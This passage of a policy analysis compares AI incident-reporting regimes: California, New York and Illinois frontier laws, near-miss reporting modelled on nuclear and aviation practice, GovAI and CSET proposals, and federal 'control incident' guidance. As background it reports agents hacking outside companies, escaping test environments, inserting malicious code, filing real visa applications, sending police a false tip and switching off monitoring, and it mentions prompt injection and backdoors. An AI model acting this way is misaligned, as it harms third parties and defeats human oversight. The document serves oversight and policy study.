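Very little is known about the reports received so far. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which publicly lists the summaries due, showed none filed as of August 2026, and no count of reports appears to be public. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found that a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. The first summary could therefore contain very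 few incidents, or none. If it contains none, that could mean that nothing serious happened or that developers didn't recognise or report what did. Regular reporting was uncommon before the law took effect. CalMatters cites a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could reveal a growing problem before anyone is hurt, but they contain the developer's assessment of its own risks, and the public can't request them either.

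### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's four clauses almost word for word.

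Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its definitions closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
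| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

New York's rule also makes it harder to delay a report by delaying a decision. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find strong evidence of deception on Monday morning and a committee confirms it the following week, the report is due on Thursday of the first week. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the committee met.

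A new office within New York's financial regulator will run the system. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, fees on developers will pay for it. The regulator has broad power to make rules, which it could use to clarify terms the statute leaves undefined, such as "loss of control". As in California, the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish no individual reports, but from 1 January 2028 it must produce an annual summary, which can recommend changes to the Act.

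In Illinois, the Attorney General and the emergency agency receive every report at the same time, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Of the three states' frontier laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits, which begin in 2028.

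Those audits partly answer an objection to the California model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An auditor with access to a company's internal records might find an incident that the company should have reported, though how often that happens will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see.

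Federal legislation could override all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Trump administration has proposed a light national framework that would override state AI laws and has created a task force to challenge them in court. California and New York will let developers meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

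### Employees as a source of reports

If a company decides that an event isn't reportable, its employees may be the only people who know about it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report the problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it.

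The threshold for these disclosures is lower than the one for company reports. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that a model deceived anyone. A safety engineer could therefore disclose a dangerous near miss that the company has no duty to report.

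Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation and brief officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in the disclosure. If a developer punishes a covered employee, the employee must first show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

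The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their narrow eligibility. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A product engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may not be covered, and outside contractors probably aren't. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act, while Illinois has its own protections.

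SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

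### A different duty for companion chatbots

California has a separate law for companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It defines them as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many conversations, and it excludes bots that only handle customer service. Its duties apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, regardless of the company's revenue or how much computation went into the model.

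From 1 July 2027, these companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. The reports must not identify users, and the office will post the data online.

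This law covers many more ordinary products than SB 53, but it produces statistics rather than incident reports. If one company reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 2,000, the first might have more distressed users, more users overall, or better detection. The law doesn't require companies to report how many people use their chatbots or how many users harmed themselves. If a user died after a conversation in which the software never recognised the danger, that conversation wouldn't be counted. People injured by a violation can sue, but the law gives them no way to report the incident to the state.

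### Why the duty is so narrow

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53 as an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may get hurt while they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design and disclose their own safety practices, and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped lead the 2025 California Report that first set out this approach, so the explanation comes partly from the people who designed it.

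One objection is that a duty this narrow produces very little evidence. If developers mostly have to report only after a death or a billion-dollar loss, legislators can't learn much about the failures that came before. Ziosi and colleagues themselves mention models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without authorisation. Neither kind of event is reportable on its own. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

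Incidents show whether the plans in a developer's published safety framework worked. Supporters of a narrow incident-reporting duty still have reasonable arguments for starting small. Developers must also publish their safety frameworks and assess risks before releasing new models, and legislators may learn more from these documents than from a handful of accident reports. A narrow duty also gives companies less reason to fight the law. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

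Part of the difficulty is that the law is meant to serve two purposes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, incident reporting is meant to track severe or high-risk events and address them promptly. A high threshold and sending the reports to an emergency office both suit that purpose. The second purpose, collecting evidence for future legislation, would require many more reports of smaller events and an agency with time to study them.

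The law's annual review by the Department of Technology doesn't solve this, because it covers the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident." Changing that definition would take another law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting.

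### Other countries

As of May 2026, no country outside the EU and the United States appears to have a comparable AI-specific duty, though several have rules that come close. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies with the most computationally intensive systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry, which is different from reporting each incident. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to report illegal content they discover and users who break the law with their services. Providers must therefore report banned political content they find in a chatbot's output, but may not have to report dangerous medical advice. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties and relies on the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, with businesses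 expected to cooperate. India's cybersecurity agency has required organisations since 2022 to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. An Indian hospital would have to report a hacker who tampered with its diagnostic software, but not a wrong diagnosis that the software produced by itself.

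## The case for reporting near misses and failures inside the developer

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the reports California, New York and Illinois require will mostly tell governments about events they would have heard of anyway. Severe accidents are rare, but the failures that lead to them are common. A regulator that studies these failures before anyone is hurt may prevent some of the severe accidents.

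Arnold and Llerena also think the state laws require information in the wrong order, because deciding whether the deception clause applies often takes the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or cyberattack, or that show a safeguard has failed.

Figures from medicine suggest how much a rule that requires reporting only harmful incidents could miss. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely used surveillance system for near misses, so nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI.

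### How nuclear power does it

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 in response to a 1978 expert review. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A "precursor" is an event that could have led to severe reactor core damage if other things had also failed.

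Plant operators send the NRC reports of events, and its staff discard the clearly minor ones. For the rest, analysts calculate the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong. If a safety component was out of order for months, they calculate how much that raised the probability over the whole period. The basic threshold is one in a million, though it is higher for sudden events at some plants.

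In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and the backup generators started. The analysts put the probability of core damage at four in a million, so the event counted as a precursor. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator wrongly closed a valve and left a reactor without one of its cooling functions for four minutes. Inspectors judged that event to have very low safety significance, and it didn't count as a precursor.

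Few reports get as far through the review as the one from South Texas did. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, which yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding on a fault the plant had not reported. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 of them (0.42%) exceeded a core-damage probability of one in a million, and three exceeded one in ten.

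### Do precursors predict accidents?

The evidence for near-miss reporting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Many safety managers rely on a "pyramid" that Herbert Heinrich drew from insurance data in the 1930s, with 300 harmless events and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide the Analysis of Risk* describes criticism of the pyramid's statistics and a later version with different ratios. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study of workplace accidents that supports Heinrich, but also cites researchers who reject his theory because they blame accidents on poor management systems.

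Better evidence comes from air traffic control. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory* found that simple reports of operational errors helped predict serious cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. But those cases are near misses, so the study does not show that the reports predict collisions.

Hunter's figures show why simply counting near misses can mislead. US plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator could have halved the number of small events without reducing the total risk much. Near-miss reports are therefore more useful for finding particular weaknesses than for scoring an industry's safety.

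AI regulators would also find it harder than nuclear regulators do to tell which near misses matter. Nuclear engineers can calculate the probability of core damage because they have detailed models of how a reactor's parts fail together. Nobody has a comparable model of a general-purpose AI agent, so AI regulators would have to rely much more on judgement.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, applied the argument to the most advanced models. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* begins by observing that the public learned of that year's agent incidents from sources other than mandatory reports: independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose.

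GovAI proposes making near misses reportable, which would remove the largest exclusion in the EU and state laws. One recent example it cites is an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Under the proposal, a developer would presumably have to report such an attempt even if the project's maintainers caught it in time.

Reporting would also include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena explain that these matter because developers are usually the first to use their own models, often in more capable versions than the public gets and sometimes with fewer safeguards. California's law already covers internal use, but few internal failures would meet its threshold of harm. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a reporting duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum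 standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to look less carefully.

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers know the most about their own failures but also have the most to lose from a full account. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but can't force anyone to follow them. Wei and Heim think this lack of power and the board's openness to outside experts make companies more willing to take part.

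GovAI's recommendation on "agent attribution" concerns how to establish whose agent did something. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. If the developer had been less forthcoming, the public might never have found out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, explains that attribution is hard because a person can give a task to an agent, which can pass part of it to another agent. Investigators then need to know who started the chain, and whether each agent was acting with a user's permissions or under its own identity.

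Investigating near misses and failures requires records, so GovAI would specify which data developers must preserve. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would keep the messages, the tools used, everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and how much freedom it had at each step. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require operators to keep logs for at least six months, but they don't list these items. Six months may also be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, since they contain personal data. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so the storage has to resist tampering.

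GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report, to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* discusses a similar protection alongside penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Such protection seems compatible with a legal duty to report. EU aviation law, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, makes reporting mandatory but does not punish the reporter, and it requires identifying details to be removed. A trial makes sense because a safe harbour that is too broad would let a company escape responsibility by reporting first.

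GovAI's last recommendation is that developers should have to plan repairs, that someone should check the repairs were made, and that the lessons should be shared with other developers. Nuclear power again shows why checking matters. Hunter reviewed the precursors linked to inspection findings and found that the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting problems.

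### CSET's hybrid model

The main alternative covers far more of the economy. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published it in two briefs. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose three channels that all lead to an independent body outside the company:

- mandatory reports, which companies must file about events that the law specifies;
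- voluntary reports from companies and professionals about events outside the legal duty;
- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

A national authority would set the minimum content of reports, and agencies in each sector would adapt it. Dixon and Frase want all three reporting channels because each has gaps. Mandatory reporting leaves out events the law doesn't cover, and voluntary reporting depends on goodwill. A federal database of voluntary patient safety reports had only 103 registered providers, although the country has 6,129 hospitals.

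They give another example from medicine. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a legal duty, because the voluntary system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, while the state's total appears to include less serious events.

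Dixon and Frase also say that New York's data led to new procedures that reduced operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A fall of eight in one year could easily be due to chance.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes that companies be required to report incidents and near misses, while reporting hazards would be voluntary. CSET and GovAI therefore agree on near misses. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a competing proposal that would require reports only for severe events and make near-miss reporting voluntary.

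CSET and GovAI differ over who takes part. GovAI focuses on frontier developers, whereas CSET's model would also cover hiring tools and face search. Angela Lipps could have filed a citizen report about her arrest under CSET's scheme, but none of GovAI's seven recommendations gives the public a way to report incidents. GovAI goes further on what happens inside the developer and on checking fixes, and only GovAI includes a safe harbour among its main recommendations. Both want independent investigations. CSET's Dixon and Frase would create a permanent agency to conduct them, and also suggest that AI systems have automatic recorders like those in aircraft.

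### Where a near miss begins, and how to count

Dixon and Frase count an event as a near miss whether chance prevented the harm or something intercepted it. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction.

Counting every intercepted harm as a near miss works well enough for cars but causes trouble with chatbots. Developers run automatic filters on what users type and what models answer. If a filter blocks instructions for making a bomb, it has intercepted a possible harm, so on a literal reading every such block is a near miss. A large provider might have thousands a day. A sensible rule would exclude cases where the normal safeguards worked and include those where they failed and only luck or a last check prevented the harm. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a normal safeguard for each kind of product.

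Incidents and near misses are hard to count. Suppose an update makes a chatbot misstate the safe dose of a painkiller. Four hundred people see the wrong dose, and three of them fall ill. A developer could count this as one incident, or as three incidents and 397 near misses.

How incidents are counted can decide whether a law applies. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "in a single incident". Even if a case met all the law's other conditions, a developer could argue that 60 injuries in 60 homes were 60 separate incidents.

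Existing systems count events differently. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database had 2,813 reports linked to 547 incidents, so several reports could describe the same event. The NRC counts precursors by reactor, so it recorded two in 2024 when a part failed in a backup generator at the Susquehanna plant and raised the risk at two reactors.

For AI, it is probably best to keep one record for each fault and link every known harm to it. Dixon and Frase's proposed form already has fields for how many people were exposed, how often the problem occurred, how long it lasted and whether the harm can be remedied. A regulator could then see that the dose error was one fault with three known victims and 400 people exposed. This would also help with harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. Sidhu and colleagues mention such harms as an argument for reporting all incidents.

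### When the agent is the attacker

Engineers usually separate safety incidents, in which a system harms people outside it, from security incidents, in which outsiders attack the system. Wei and Heim give practical reasons for handling them differently. Companies can often patch a security hole, and publishing the details too early may help attackers. AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model, and other companies need the details to learn from them.

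Agents blur this distinction. If an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to, the same event is a safety failure for its developer and a cyberattack on the other company. Pustozerova and colleagues note that ordinary security reporting is based on the assumption that the attacker is malicious and the operator of the attacked system is the victim. In this example, the intruder is the developer's own software, and there may be no malicious person involved.

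A different problem arises when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page and deletes a customer's files. The agent is then both the target of the attack and the cause of the harm. Sometimes an authorised user asks for something dangerous and the agent does it, with no attacker involved. Whether that counts as a security incident depends on whom the system's designers assumed they could trust.

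If safety and security reports go to different offices, companies may report the hijacking of an AI agent twice or not at all. A hijacking that hasn't yet caused any of the harms listed in the AI Act also falls outside Article 73, however serious the breach.

### Volume, cost and small agencies

The most obvious objection to reporting near misses is the number of reports. If there are 300 near misses for each harmful event, an agency that now expects 100 reports a year could receive another 30,000. Arnold and Llerena reply that a company could send a simple notice at first, and a fuller report once it has resolved the problem or if officials ask for one. Dixon and Frase would give the public a shorter form than the one for companies.

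The nuclear record supports this reply, but only for a small industry. NRC staff received only 165 reports in 2024 and screened out 85% of them. There are few frontier developers, so GovAI's proposal might produce a manageable number of reports. The NRC's experience doesn't show that an agency could cope with near misses from every employer that uses a hiring tool.

Short forms can, however, miss new kinds of problems. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* compares two kinds of financial report filed with the US Treasury. The simpler, structured one is easy to analyse, while the one with room for open-ended description is messier but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Near-miss reporting is supposed to reveal new problems, so a form made up only of tick boxes would partly defeat its purpose.

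Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports, and would let companies anonymise and combine their reports to avoid being punished for finding problems. This would probably save companies time, but Arnold and Llerena give no results from such a scheme, and combining events can hide the details that explain a particular failure.

The usual response to concerns about the burden on small firms is to exempt companies below a certain size, as the state laws do. Dixon and Frase also want the reporting duty to be proportionate to the harm and the company, but they don't settle the details. A size threshold is a reasonable way to limit costs, but nobody has measured how many near misses would go unreported because of it. A small company's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large company's. Exempt firms could still use CSET's voluntary channel, though few probably would, judging by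 the hospital figures.

Companies afraid of penalties might also report every trivial event to protect themselves, though clear definitions and safe harbours should reduce that temptation. But the evidence Wei and Heim cite is about companies reporting too little. When the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This is good evidence for precise definitions, but it concerns breaches that had already happened and doesn't show that a broad duty to report near misses would avoid too many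 trivial reports.

Small agencies are the hardest problem. Arnold and Llerena concede that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security threats, and that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about companies' internal use of models. They want federal officials to receive the reports and outside auditors to help assess them. IAPS suggests funding government bodies to build their own expertise. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows that a single contact point can take reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forward them to the responsible agencies. But those agencies already have staff who understand oil spills and trains, while most offices that would receive AI reports would first have to hire people who understand AI agents.

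## The case for voluntary and confidential reporting

Usually only the people involved in a near miss know that it happened, so a regulator hears about it if one of them reports it. They have good reasons not to. An engineer who admits that she left a test environment connected to the internet may lose her job, and someone suing her employer may quote her report in court. Supporters of voluntary and confidential reporting think a regulator will learn more by promising not to use reports against the people who send them than by threatening those who stay silent.

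Advocates of voluntary and confidential reporting usually cite aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

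### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting scheme and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA's reason was that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* from AOPA, a pilots' association. NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

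A pilot who misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace can report the mistake to NASA under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or "any other person" can also report, and the programme accepts potential problems as well as actual ones. NASA's analysts read the pilot's report, label it so that researchers can search for it, and remove identifying details. They also date-stamp the part of the form with her name on it and send it back, so that she has proof she reported and NASA no longer has her name. Reports of accidents or crimes aren't confidential, and NASA refers them to the authorities.

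The FAA may still find out about the flight from radar. It doesn't see her report unless she introduces it herself, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. She would do that to avoid a penalty, which the FAA waives on four conditions. The first two are in Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* and the others in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

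- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not call her qualifications into question;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still find that a violation occurred. Rotor & Wing International quotes an earlier version of the rules, under which the FAA would impose "neither a civil penalty nor certificate suspension" even if it found a violation. The first condition is also stricter than it sounds. Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

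The words "should have known" in the last condition would be useful in AI law. They mean that a pilot gains nothing by failing to notice an obvious mistake. California's reporting period starts only when a developer "discovers" an incident, so a developer could gain time by failing to notice one.

### What the aviation record shows

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. NASA alerts regulators and companies that could fix a particular problem, and publishes the anonymised reports in a database that accident investigators and academics use. *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true. Its job is to pass the information to authorities that can investigate.

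These figures are good evidence that people will use a confidential channel run by an agency that can't punish them. They don't show how many accidents the channel has prevented, and flying has become safer since 1976 for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. AOPA's Jim McClay calls the system "one of the most effective tools we have" for spotting trends before they become accidents. He has long experience with the subject, but his association's members benefit from the waiver.

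The reports are also a biased sample. Pilots who think radar has caught them have an extra reason to file, while those who never noticed their mistake can't file. If reports of runway confusion double, the runways may have become more dangerous, or pilots may trust the reporting system more. The system can therefore reveal a problem but can't show how common it is.

The comparison with AI has another weakness that its supporters tend to overlook. NASA told the White House budget office that ASRS reports come from individuals, "not business entities", whereas much of the AI debate is about what companies should disclose. The closest AI equivalent to ASRS would let an engineer at OpenAI or Google report to a neutral body without her employer's permission.

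Aviation companies disclose their own apparent breaches through other programmes, such as the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), which covers manufacturers and other approved companies. AviationPros warns that under a similar programme the FAA can refuse leniency if it doubts that a company is qualified to do its work, and can shut the company down. A company that discloses this way is negotiating with its regulator, so it has much weaker protection than pilots get from NASA.

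Removing names from reports would also hide identities less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have strayed into the same airspace, but only a few companies could have built an agent that broke into a major software platform.

### Control incidents and near misses

The US government has adopted the voluntary part of this model for advanced AI. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to deployers. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the document applies it to agents that already exist. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls,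 independent testing for frontier AI systems*, links the guidance to a summer in which several developers' models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations.

The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task or preserve human oversight. The incident may happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that something much like a control incident occurred when an Anthropic model submitted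 real visa applications to the State Department after a practice form failed to load.

A *control near miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agent nearly broke its limits, whether or not doing so would have hurt anyone. If an agent escapes from a test environment and does no damage, the federal agencies class the event as a full incident, while most of the definitions in earlier sections would class it as a near miss at most.

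The NSA's (2026) press release partly departs from the agencies' own definition by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the *user's* intent. An agent that switches off its monitoring inside a sealed test environment has compromised a control, even though it has had no obvious impact on the real world. A company deciding whether to report should therefore use the guidance rather than the press release.

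### Why hijacked agents don't count

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the agent reads, and actions caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model. The agencies would not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

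The exclusion follows a distinction NIST staff had drawn in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI, such as prompt injection and model theft, from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The distinction is useful because after a hijacking the company needs to find the attacker and close the route they used, but if no attacker was involved, it needs to find out why the agent broke its limits and whether it will do so again.

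When the report is due, the company may not yet know whether an attacker caused the event. Suppose an agent reads 300 web pages and then deletes a customer's database. Someone has to search those pages for hidden commands before the company can classify the event. The company could wait for the answer and report late, or assume there was an attacker and not report a control incident at all. It would be safer to treat the event as a control incident until the evidence shows otherwise.

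The definition of a control incident also leaves out most of the harm that ordinary AI products do. Raunak and Cihon's category of harm caused by AI includes false output and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. But an agent causes a control incident only by breaking its operator's limits, so the definition excludes a chatbot that gives dangerous advice within those limits and a face-search tool that returns the wrong woman's photograph.

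### The ten practices

The guidance groups the practices by stage:

- **Prepare.** (1) Build technical controls. Agents should get only the access they need, clear instructions about the limits of the task, and network connections restricted where possible to an approved list. (2) Get the organisation ready, with severity scores for incidents and near misses, drills, outside auditors and a channel through which affected third parties can report.
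- **Detect.** (3) Monitor for unexpected activity, and (4) check that the monitors work and that nobody can tamper with them.
- **Respond.** (5) Collect, keep and analyse evidence, and (6) shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover.** (7) Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work.
- **Report.** (8) Coordinate with affected parties, (9) notify the government, and (10) share information publicly.

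Under the first practice, developers should build their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Johnson reports that, under the guidance, developers should also avoid relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents, and executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The last three practices concern people who need different information. If an agent has broken into a software company, the company needs to know which accounts the agent used and when, so it can lock them and look for damage. It needs this within hours, long before anyone understands the cause. The inbound channel in the second practice matters too, because the company may notice the intrusion before the developer does.

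Government officials need enough detail to compare one event with another. Hoefer explains that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. He argues that, over time, those reports could show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. This depends on developers keeping good records, and Hoefer notes that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

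The public, including smaller developers and the agents' future customers, mainly needs to know what failed and what has changed since. A developer can usually explain that without publishing the details of a security vulnerability. As with the other nine practices, no law requires developers to publish this explanation.

### The White House's process

The White House has taken a harder line than the agencies. In early October 2026 its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers report any incident with their models "immediately" and act fast to repair the damage. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting the day before the agencies published their guidance. There it gave Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the War Department, the job of working out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early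 November Hoefer described the government as still building its reporting system.

Congress has passed no law that requires such disclosure, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused. A requirement to disclose "immediately" must also specify when the duty begins. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the duty had begun at detection, the police would have learned of the error a week or two sooner at most, after the false tip had been on file for about two months.

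The task force's demand is broader than the guidance. Hoefer says the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to violate its restrictions. Michael's process could therefore accept reports of model hijacking and misuse that don't count as control incidents, although developers would then need to know which events to report to which office.

Choosing Michael to receive the reports also departs from the aviation model. NASA was a good recipient because it had no power to penalize pilots. The War Department buys AI from some of the companies that would report to it, and it could stop buying from a company after reading about its failures. Unless the process keeps reports away from the people who award contracts, developers have a reason to be careful about what they write.

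NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which covers a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating the government's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, improving information sharing, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until someone settles those responsibilities, a developer and a deployer can each assume, under any reporting scheme, that the other will report.

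### What developers tell each other

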